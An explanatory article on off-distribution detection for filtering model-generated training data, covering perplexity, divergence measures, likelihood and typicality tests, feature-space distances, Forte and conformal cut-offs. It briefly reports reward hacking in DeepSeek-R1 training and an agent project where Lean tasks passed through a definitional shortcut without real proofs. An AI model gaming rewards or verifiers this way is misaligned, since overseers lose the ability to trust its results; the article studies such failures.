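# Off-distribution detection for training data: how far a sample can drift before it is unsafe to learn from

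## What makes a training sample off-distribution, and what makes it unsafe?

Off-distribution detection, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in the literature, means deciding whether a sample comes from the same source as an existing dataset. Researchers developed it mainly for models in use. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals should flag a chest X-ray instead of naming a species. Language models are now increasingly trained on text that language models wrote, and developers also use OOD detection to help decide which of that text is safe to train on. However, being unusual and being unsafe to learn from are different properties, and people often mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of the other.

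### One round of self-training

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, started from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A PaLM 2 model, a Google language model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A program discarded every solution whose final answer did not match the known one. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not greatly outnumber hard ones in the training data. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on the remaining solutions, and the improved model wrote the solutions for the next round. After three rounds, the larger PaLM 2 model solved 41.9% of the test problems.

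The solutions in this example are self-generated data, meaning training data produced by the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or a simulator it learned. The human-written solutions included in MATH are the trusted corpus, the data used to judge new samples. Drift is the movement of generated samples away from that corpus.

The recipe has become routine since an early version appeared in *STaR* (2022). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled several answers per prompt, kept the correct ones and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, drew four candidates per query, applied three filters and ended with about a million examples.

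Singh and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of human-written and model-written solutions to about 5,000 problems, using one solution per problem. The model-written solutions made better training data. They suggested that this was because model-written solutions are "more in-distribution" than human ones, which makes sense only if "in-distribution" is measured against the model rather than the human corpus.

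### Near to what?

A sample is near the corpus if it resembles what people wrote, near the model if the current model would readily have produced it, and near the truth if what it states is correct. A sample is often near one of these and far from another. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), for example, the model's own output had much lower perplexity than human text on all four datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the human text was farther from the model even though it represents the corpus.

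In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated a sample's closeness to the model from its correctness. They fine-tuned small models on three sets of MATH solutions: human-written solutions, solutions from a more capable model that reached the right answer, and solutions from such a model that reached the wrong answer. After training on the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of the test problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 19%, no better than they did with four worked examples in the prompt instead. Both solved 23% after training on the model-written solutions with right answers. For Gemma-2-2B, even the solutions with wrong answers led to a higher score than the human ones.

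These figures warrant some caution because they are the best test scores each run reached, and many of the "wrong" solutions consisted largely of sound steps. Correctness also mattered a great deal on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% on it after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones.

A proof can be correct even if it is far from the corpus. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without access to the existing proofs. They compared the earlier results that each proof cited with the citations in Heath's English translation, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of citations that two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6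 had a similarity of about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with Heath. About 27% of the proofs took a different but valid route to the result. Independent runs often took such a route for the same proposition, so these proofs are also close to what the model tends to produce.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.37 overstates how different the mathematics is. About 68% of the proofs followed Heath's logical path but differed in how detailed their citations were, for example by naming a postulate that Heath left implicit. The corpus is also a single book, and an AI judged the proofs' validity, with two human experts checking part of its work. Individual proofs provide stronger evidence. The AI system AxiomProver found a proof for *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) that passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. At first glance, that proof does not resemble the paper's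 own account for human readers. For the problem in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a search found no earlier human solution, so there was no known human proof to compare with the AI's.

Conversely, a false statement can be familiar in wording and easy for the model to produce. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The private models often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but the ordinary model scored higher on FactScore, which measures how much of a text's factual content is supported by a reference source. Across individual texts, low perplexity did not predict accuracy.

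The older terms for distribution shift cover only part of this question. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides such changes in text into background shift and semantic shift. According to *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), background shift changes style or domain but not the labels, while semantic shift introduces new meanings, such as a class absent from the training data. A proof in Lean code instead of English prose is a background shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" differently, to mean a changed relation between input and label, which better fits a wrong solution to a familiar problem.

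Checking whether a sample is correct requires a verifier that does not depend on how familiar the sample looks. But verifiers can accept flawed work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks were accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Even a genuine Lean proof establishes only the formal statement as written, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

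### The basic measures, with small calculations

To compute perplexity, a reference model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 0.693, 0.693 and 6.908. Their average is 2.247, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 9.46. If all four tokens had probability 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Four tokens at about 0.106 each would also give 9.46, so perplexity alone is not enough to tell whether one token is bizarre or every token is slightly odd. A single unlikely token also has less effect in a longer sample. Among 39 tokens of probability 0.5, the same 0.001 token yields a perplexity of only 2.34.

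In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this dilution. If a transformer of a common type can copy some arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones correctly and with near certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though the correct copy has very low perplexity. They tested a string of zeros against the same string with a one at the end. On the second string, the model predicts zeros to the end, so it gets only the last token wrong, which barely affects the average. With 999 tokens predicted with certainty and one given probability 0.001, perplexity is 1.007. A wrong digit in a long worked solution could pass a perplexity filter in much the same way.

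Perplexity can mislead in other ways on short texts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows a handful of continuations in which one made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that a fluent sentence about a sleeping dog can have low perplexity even when the task was to reproduce a sentence about the weather.

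The remaining measures compare two distributions. Suppose that people and a model solve the same geometry problem by three methods, in these proportions:

| Method | People | Model | Density ratio (model ÷ people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Construction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trial and error | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The density ratio is an outcome's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. The model is 1.6 times as likely as people to use algebra, so the ratio for algebra is 1.6. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, this ratio is called the importance ratio.

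KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over samples from the first distribution. It is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.5, or about 0.24, with the model's distribution first, but infinite with the people's distribution first, because people sometimes use trial and error and the model never does. Anyone reporting a KL divergence therefore has to state its direction.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences: (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.3. It is also the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two distributions.

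Support is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. The human distribution's support includes all three methods, but the model's lacks trial and error. If one in a hundred of the model's solutions switches from construction to a method that no person uses, total variation rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, while the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the human distribution rises from 0.24 to infinity. The choice of measure therefore determines whether a rare departure from the corpus counts as trivial or unbounded.

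A language model gives every possible token some probability, so its support is all text unless a sampling rule excludes some tokens. Singh and colleagues drew each token from the 40 most likely candidates, so any text that required a token outside those 40 was outside the support of their generated data.

### One sample and many

A distance score for a single sample, such as its perplexity, does not show how far apart two distributions are. If the model in the table solved every problem by algebra, each solution would use the most common human method, and checking them one at a time against the corpus would give no reason to reject any of them. But the half of human solutions that use other methods would be missing, so the total variation distance would be 0.5. A distribution can drift by losing variety as well as by moving into unfamiliar regions, and a loss of variety cannot be detected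 from any single sample.

In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), models rewrote machine text to read like human prose. Measured with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, the human reference text had an average perplexity of 23.69, while the rewrites by Mistral-7B averaged 9.03. A person could easily write one sentence with a perplexity of 9, but a whole collection that averages 9 is too predictable to be human. According to the paper, a difference in register may explain part of the gap between the two averages.

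Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, make the same point about synthetic data in general, writing that its failures are "not always identifiable from individual samples alone". Their filter therefore first compares the change a batch would make to the model with the change real data would make, and examines single samples only when the batch falls outside a set range. Requiring every sample to be close to the original examples is the opposite mistake. Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering with Confidence*, warn that a filter based on this similarity favours near-copies over the broader distribution the examples came from, so a strict filter can itself cause inward drift.

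### Five ways a sample can do harm

A sample is unsafe to learn from if training on it, alone or with similar samples, makes the model worse in a way that matters. Such training can introduce false content, damage unrelated knowledge, cause errors that compound over rounds of training, destabilise optimisation, or produce unwanted behaviour.

False content gets into training data because the usual filter checks only the final answer. *STaR* noted that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as yes-or-no questions, let many poor explanations through. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, more than half of the invalid reasoning traces passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only when checked against the problem's logical dependencies. The gap between how often answers were right and how often the reasoning was valid widened as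 problems became harder than those in training.

Even entirely true samples can cause forgetting, which is damage to unrelated knowledge. To limit forgetting, Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round. When they continued from the latest model instead, it did about as well on the practised coding problems but substantially worse on HumanEval, a separate coding test.

A related loss can go undetected when a model is tested only on questions like those it practiced. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, trained a small model on its own practice answers to teach it two invented rules about a fictional battery. The model wrote the answers either from the rules alone or with a worked solution in view, and only answers with a correct result were used for training. Both versions later scored 87.5% on practice-type questions with new values. On questions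 that required the same rule twice in a row, the rules-only version scored 58.3% and the worked-solution version scored 23.6%. The worked-solution answers were shorter, so that version had also trained on less text. With training amounts roughly matched, the gap shrank to 16.3 points in one pair of datasets and to an inconclusive 6.2 points in another.

Errors compound because of the training loop more than because of any single sample in it. Whatever passes the filter in one round makes the next model more likely to produce it again, which in the extreme case leads to model collapse. More rounds can also hurt for other reasons. Singh and colleagues saw test performance on coding problems fall in the second round, and they suspected overfitting to a small set of problems.

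Unstable optimisation is a problem with the size of the training update, regardless of the sample's content. Guo and colleagues controlled update size with a clip ratio, which limits how much the density ratio between the current model and the model that generated the sample can influence an update. They report that a low clip ratio removed the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

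Correct answers can come with unwanted behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes mixed languages, and its developers filtered such traces out of the training set. They also used rewards from a learned model of human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Using these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds shortcuts to a high score.

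There is no reason to expect these harms to begin at the same distance. A fluent falsehood can do harm with no measurable drift, and a valid proof of a proposition in Euclid contains nothing false, however far it is from Heath's. The precautions also limit different quantities. A clip ratio bounds a density ratio, the 400 steps bound exposure to one kind of reward, and the return to the original model bounds accumulated change. A single perplexity cut-off, beyond which a filter rejects a sample, cannot replace all of them.

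## How is a sample's distance from the corpus measured?

A distance score measures how unusual a sample is relative to a corpus or a model. Most scores belong to one of five families: likelihood under a model of the corpus, the ratio of that likelihood to the likelihood under another model, distance in a learned feature space, disagreement among several models, and the output of a classifier that distinguishes corpus samples from candidates. Gradient-based scores are different because they measure how much a sample would change the model. None of the five families comes with a cut-off, but general methods such as conformal calibration can supply one.

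Researchers have mostly compared these scores on images, where foreign samples are easy to recognize, such as a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random foreign sample as more unusual than a random corpus sample. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A result far below 50% means the score tends to rank corpus samples as more unusual than foreign ones.

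### Likelihood and perplexity

Likelihood scores need a generative model of the corpus, which assigns a probability or density p(x) to any sample x. The score is −log p(x), usually divided by the sample's length. For text, this average is the logarithm of perplexity. For images, researchers report bits per dimension, which is the same average in base-2 logarithms over all the pixel values (3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour image).

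Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging samples with low likelihood, a method recommended since the 1990s, can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image model that computes likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the house numbers had the higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap of 1.075 bits per value corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times as high.

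Two other types of image model gave the same result, as did other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on clothing photographs scored handwritten digits at 1.833 bits per dimension and unseen clothing at 2.958. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so outliers were not responsible. Stopping the training early did not help.

The effect is not symmetric, however. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. To see how variance can contribute, suppose that the corpus follows a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A foreign dataset follows a Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average log-likelihood under the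 corpus distribution is 375 higher than the corpus's own (in natural logarithms). Data that has lost variety can therefore receive a higher likelihood than the corpus itself, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to detect drift in self-generated data.

### Why the most probable sample is not typical

In the same Gaussian, the density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never fall near it. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000 ≈ 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre.

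The density at a radius of 31.6 is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^500, or about 10^217. Samples still fall there because the volume of a thin shell grows with the 999th power of its radius, which outweighs the falling density until the radius reaches about 31.6. The point at the exact centre has the highest likelihood, but the distribution would practically never produce it.

Text can have low perplexity and still be unlike typical text in the corpus. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a perplexity of 1.67. Real sequences usually contain around 40 tails and have a perplexity near 1.96. A filter that rejects only high perplexity would rank the 100 heads above almost any real sequence.

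Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that rejects samples for being too probable as well as too improbable. The typical set of a distribution contains the samples whose average negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy H, which is the expected value of that quantity. A batch of M samples passes if

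|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is the cut-off. They estimated H by averaging over the training data. A test like this could flag the Mistral-7B rewrites discussed earlier, which as a collection were too predictable to be human.

The test works much better on batches than on single samples. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. It also fails when foreign data has likelihoods similar to those of the training data. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, and the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to the entropy than the average for held-out faces.

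The type of model can affect the result as much as the data does. With models trained on images of clothing, the test flagged 99% of pairs of letter images using one type of model, but only about 1% of batches of 25 using another.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the corpus model with a background model:

log p_background(x) − log p_corpus(x).

A high value means that the sample is more probable under the background model than under the corpus model. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a version by Ren and colleagues (2019), who modelled the background using perturbed copies of the original data. Features that any model can easily predict raise both likelihoods, so their effect largely cancels out. In text, a bland sentence would be probable under both a general language model and one fine-tuned on the trusted corpus, so its blandness would not make it seem closer to the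 corpus.

Bayes' rule gives a good theoretical reason to use a ratio. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the probability that a sample came from another distribution depends on its likelihood under that distribution divided by its likelihood under the corpus. Neither likelihood alone determines the ratio.

A more accurate model of the corpus can be worse at detecting foreign data, as their one-dimensional example shows. The corpus is a Gaussian centred on 0, the foreign data is a Gaussian centred on 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Under the true model of the corpus, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign, and the AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left of 0 would rank larger numbers as more unusual, which is the correct order here, and its AUROC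 would approach 92%.

The drawback of comparing against a background model is that someone has to specify that model. If it is built from perturbed text, it is useful to the extent that real drift resembles the perturbations.

### Distance in a feature space

Feature-based scores use an encoder, a network that turns each sample into a list of numbers z called its features. They also require the features of the corpus, but not a generative model of the raw data.

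Mahalanobis distance treats the corpus as a single elliptical cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary, separately and together. The score is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

For uncorrelated features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean on each feature, squared and summed over all features. A value 10 units from the mean adds 1 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 10, but 100 if it is 1. An influential version from 2018 fits a separate mean for each class in the corpus and uses the distance to the nearest one, so it needs class labels.

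Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance from z to the k-th closest corpus sample and make no assumption about how the corpus is distributed. If a corpus consists of proofs and recipes, its mean may lie in the empty space between them. A document that fell there would have a very low Mahalanobis distance despite being like neither, but its nearest neighbours would be far away. The method requires keeping all the corpus features available for searching.

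*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues with showing that this simple method could match the best detectors of the time. But the method relies on foreign samples having features relatively far from those of the corpus. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it works well on samples that are very different from the corpus but is less accurate on similar ones. Self-generated data will often be similar, and so harder to detect, because the model producing it learned from the corpus.

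Mahalanobis distance has the typicality problem too, because it is in effect a likelihood score applied to features. Apart from a constant, it is −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian, so a sample at the exact centre of the cloud gets the best score even if real samples never fall there. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) deliberately applies likelihood to features and reports results competitive with other methods that need no labels. Changing the encoder made more difference than changing the score.

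*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares many image encoders and finds that classification accuracy is a poor guide for choosing one. Encoders that were more than 10 points more accurate than others were often no better at detecting off-distribution samples.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensemble methods train several models on the same corpus, for example from different random starting points, and measure how far their predictions differ. The usual formula splits uncertainty into two parts:

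entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The mutual information measures how much the models disagree. If two models both give a yes-or-no question 50/50 odds, the total entropy is 0.693 and the disagreement is 0, which suggests the question is ambiguous. If one gives 90/10 and the other 10/90, the total is still 0.693, but each model's own entropy is only 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. Models trained on the same corpus should agree where it has data but can differ elsewhere. MOReL, a reinforcement learning method, uses disagreement among learned simulators in this way.

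Li and colleagues object that disagreement in such an ensemble reflects uncertainty about labels, not about where a sample came from. With enough corpus data, the models become nearly identical and agree even on foreign samples, so disagreement no longer identifies them. They tested this with a Bayesian approximation to an ensemble that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection got worse as they added training data. This is a drawback for a score meant to protect a large corpus, and training several large language models is also expensive.

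### A classifier that tells corpus from candidate

It is also possible to learn the difference between the two sets directly. Label the corpus samples 0 and the candidate samples 1, train a classifier on equal numbers of each, and let c(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is a candidate. For an ideal classifier,

c(x) = p_candidate(x) / (p_candidate(x) + p_corpus(x)),

so c(x) / (1 − c(x)) is the density ratio. For an algebraic solution in the earlier geometry example, the ideal output is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.615, and 0.615 / 0.385 gives back the ratio of 1.6. If candidates outnumber corpus samples by ten to one in the training set, the result has to be divided by ten.

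The classifier's accuracy also measures how far apart the two sets are as a whole. *Diffusion-nested Auto-Regressive Synthesis of Heterogeneous Tabular Data* (2024) uses this method, called a classifier two-sample test, to check how hard synthetic records are to distinguish from real ones. With equal numbers of samples from each set, the best achievable accuracy is (1 + total variation distance) / 2. In the geometry example, where the distance was 0.3, that is 65%. An accuracy near 50% does not establish that the sets are close, since the classifier may be poor.

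The main limitation is that the classifier learns what counts as off-distribution only from the examples in its training data. Li and colleagues trained an image network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", which contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

A classifier that measures distance from the corpus has to be trained on examples of the kind of data it will score. This is a severe problem for a system in use, because nobody knows in advance what it will encounter. It is a much smaller problem for filtering self-generated data, because the candidates already exist. Developers can train the classifier on some of them and score the rest, repeating this in each round as the model changes.

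Another weakness, harder to avoid in this setting, is that the classifier will use any difference between model and human text. If the model ends every solution with "Final answer:" and people never do, c(x) will be close to 1 for every candidate, and the enormous density ratios will reflect only formatting, not the mathematics.

### Fidelity, coverage and authenticity

Because all of these scores rate a sample by its distance from the corpus, a copy of a corpus sample would do very well on most of them, though it adds nothing new. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures three properties separately: fidelity (synthetic samples look real), coverage (they represent the variety of real data) and authenticity (they are not copies).

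Their fidelity measure, α-precision, is the proportion of synthetic samples that fall in the smallest region containing a share α of the real distribution. To find this region, they trained a network to map real data into a ball, then took the radius that enclosed a share α of the real samples. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses a simpler version that normalises the data and measures distance from its centre.

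A sample at the exact centre of the ball passes for every α, so checking samples one at a time misses the same problem that likelihood misses. The full curve reveals it, because a generator that matches the real data places a share α of its samples in the region for each α, while a generator that placed every sample at the centre would score 1 for every α. Its summary score, which is 1 minus twice the average gap between the measured value and α, would be 0.

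Coverage, or β-recall, reverses the comparison by measuring the share of real samples that fall within the region holding the most typical fraction β of synthetic ones. To estimate this, Alaa and colleagues counted a real sample as covered if one of those synthetic samples was at least as close to it as its k-th nearest real neighbour. They tested the measure on generated images of handwritten digits by gradually replacing the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Coverage fell steadily, but the fidelity score did not, because every image still looked like a digit. Older versions of precision and recall, which only compare the supports of the two distributions, barely changed until the other digits had disappeared.

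The authenticity test separates a realistic sample from a copied one by comparing two distances:

1. Find the real training sample closest to the synthetic sample, and measure the distance between them.
2. Measure the distance from that real sample to its own nearest real neighbour.
3. Treat the synthetic sample as a copy if its distance is no greater than the real neighbour's.

For instance, if a synthetic patient record is 0.2 from a real record whose nearest real neighbour is 1.5 away, the synthetic record counts as a copy under the test. At a distance of 2 it would count as authentic. Because the threshold depends on the local spacing of the data, the rule needs no universal definition of "too close". But it may be too strict around isolated records, where a genuinely new sample can be closer to the isolated record than its nearest real neighbour is.

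The winning entry in a 2020 competition to generate synthetic intensive care data only added random noise to real patient records. It did well on fidelity and coverage, but when Alaa and colleagues applied the test, they found it to be one of the least authentic entries.

The scores can also be used to filter training data. After unrealistic and copied records were discarded from a synthetic set of COVID-19 patients, a model trained on the rest predicted deaths among real patients with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.76 without filtering. The gain is small, but it is a direct measurement of how filtering affected training, which most work on detection lacks.

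### Forte and what came after it

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, combined several statistics of this kind into one detector. Each sample has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. For every candidate, Forte computes:

- **Precision:** whether the candidate lies in the neighbourhood of any corpus sample.
- **Density:** how many corpus neighbourhoods contain the candidate, divided by k times the size of the corpus.
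- **Recall:** what share of the corpus lies in the candidate's own neighbourhood.
- **Coverage:** whether the nearest corpus sample lies in the candidate's own neighbourhood.

Forte first compares one part of the corpus with another to learn what values these statistics normally take. It then flags candidates whose values are unusual. The features come from three general-purpose image encoders: CLIP, ViT-MSN and DINOv2.

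Ganguly and colleagues report the following AUROC percentages with CIFAR-10 as the corpus. WAIC combines the likelihoods from an ensemble of models, and DoSE, an earlier method, models the distribution of several likelihood-based statistics.

| Score | CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | CelebA (faces) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.0 | 91.4 | 6.5 |
| WAIC | 53.2 | 92.8 | 14.3 |
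| Typicality test | 54.8 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 48.1 | 80.1 | 64.2 |
| DoSE | 56.9 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Forte (Gaussian mixture version) | 97.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The likelihood ratio and the typicality test both correct much of plain likelihood's failure on house numbers, but they do worse than plain likelihood on faces. Every score except Forte fails on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The comparison is somewhat unequal because Forte's encoders were trained on huge image collections, while the other scores relied on generative models trained only on CIFAR-10.

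Forte also did well on synthetic images. Its AUROC was 98% on pictures of golden retrievers that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the breed's name, compared with 76% for a simpler detector using CLIP features. Forte's AUROC dropped to 68% when the generator only lightly altered real photographs.

Recall and coverage depend on how closely the candidates are spaced, so a candidate's score depends partly on the batch it arrives in. This could help reveal a loss of variety, but it also means the same solution could pass a filter in one batch and fail in another.

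Nothing has clearly superseded Forte, but later work casts doubt on whether such an elaborate detector is necessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared plain Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model to examine the local shape of the feature distribution. Neither used class labels. With the largest version tested of DINOv3, a newer image encoder, Mahalanobis distance scored 97.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and ReSCOPED scored 96.9%.

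They did not test Forte, and they prepared the images differently, so its 97.6% is not directly comparable, but the results suggest that much of Forte's advantage over older methods came from its encoders. On a harder pair of tests based on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the smallest encoder to 0.5 with the largest. Neither detector was close to perfect on these tests. Mahalanobis distance scored 86.5% on one and 90.8% on the other.

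### Unfamiliar features, uncertain answers and foreign samples

Li and colleagues make a more general argument against detectors built on classifiers. These detectors count it as evidence that a sample comes from a different distribution if its features are far from those of the corpus, or if the classifier is unsure which label to give it. But a sample can have any of these three properties without the others.

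A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks did not have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance. Even an encoder with the right features has many irrelevant ones that add noise to the distance. Keeping only the directions that best separated the corpus from a given foreign dataset improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required foreign examples, and the directions that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others.

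A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable measure of a sample's distance from the corpus. Photographs that show several objects have more than one valid label, so a classifier is unsure about them even though they belong to the corpus. Uncertainty scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about foreign samples. The language model BART was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence in the Multi-NLI dataset follows from another. An uncertainty cut-off that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets.

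SNLI poses the same kind of question with the same possible answers, so BART's confidence may often have been justified. Justified confidence on an SNLI sample still counts as a failure of detection, but the sample might be good to train on.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that their examples are most convincing for encoders trained only to sort the corpus into its own classes. A general-purpose encoder's training encourages it to distinguish cats from dogs. Barkley and colleagues do not address Li and colleagues' argument directly, but they show that detection with general-purpose encoders improves with scale and requires no labels.

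Li and colleagues had anticipated this. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both corpus and foreign images to estimate the best any feature-based method could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult dataset, so the newer results reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Li and colleagues treat that classifier as an unattainable ideal because a normal detector has no foreign examples to learn from. This limit doesn't apply to self-generated data, because the developer can have the model write as many examples as a detector needs to learn the relevant directions. But detecting whether a sample comes from a different distribution is no longer useful, since every self-generated sample comes from the model and a perfect detector would reject them all. A filter needs the density ratio, which measures how much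 more likely the model is to produce a given sample than people are.

### Unusual prompts and unusual answers

A text training sample usually has two parts, a prompt and an answer. The probability of the whole sample is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the answer given the prompt, so a single score may not distinguish an unlikely prompt from an unlikely answer.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and its answer has 20. If the prompt is strange, with an average negative log-probability of 4 per token, and the answer is ordinary, with an average of 1, the perplexity of the whole text is 33. If the prompt averages 1 and the answer 4, it is only 4.5. A filter using the full text would reject the ordinary answer and keep the strange one. Perplexity over the answer's tokens alone, with the prompt as context, is 2.7 for the ordinary answer and 55 for the strange one.

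Most tests of feature-based detectors on text use prompts. Barkley and colleagues averaged a language model's internal features over all the tokens of a request and used Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of a kind absent from the corpus. On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, AUROC was 90.3% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 79.1% with BERT, a much older model. On a second benchmark, which used text from other sources as the foreign data, BERT scored slightly higher than Qwen3, at 96.5% to 95.1%. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies Forte to text using three sentence encoders and treats harmful prompts as the foreign samples.

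These results provide little evidence about whether the same methods would detect an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. Averaging features over a prompt and its answer would also dilute the effect of a short answer, much as it does with perplexity. In Singh and colleagues' self-training recipe, every prompt came from the MATH collection, and a detector that used only prompts would have given all 32 solutions to a problem the same score.

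The density ratio for a whole sample is the ratio for the prompt multiplied by the ratio for the answer given the prompt. If the corpus and the candidates contain the same prompts in the same proportions, the prompt's ratio is 1, and a classifier trained on complete samples estimates the ratio for the answer alone. Singh and colleagues' comparison of human and model solutions to the same problems suits this method. When a model also writes the prompts, the two ratios need separate estimates, because a new question with a familiar kind of answer can have the same overall ratio as a familiar question with a new kind of answer.

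## How is the cut-off chosen, and how often is it wrong?

A distance score needs a cut-off before it can be used as a filter. One simple method is to score 1,000 samples from the trusted corpus, find the value that only 5% of them exceed, and reject any candidate that scores above it. These samples must be held out from the training of the model or classifier behind the score. A model usually gives its training samples a higher probability than new ones from the same source, so a cut-off set on training samples would be too strict and reject more than 5% of good new data.

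### Conformal p-values

A quantile of 1,000 scores is only an estimate. The conformal p-value gives a guarantee that holds for any number of held-out samples. With n of them, called calibration samples,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the candidate's) / (n + 1).

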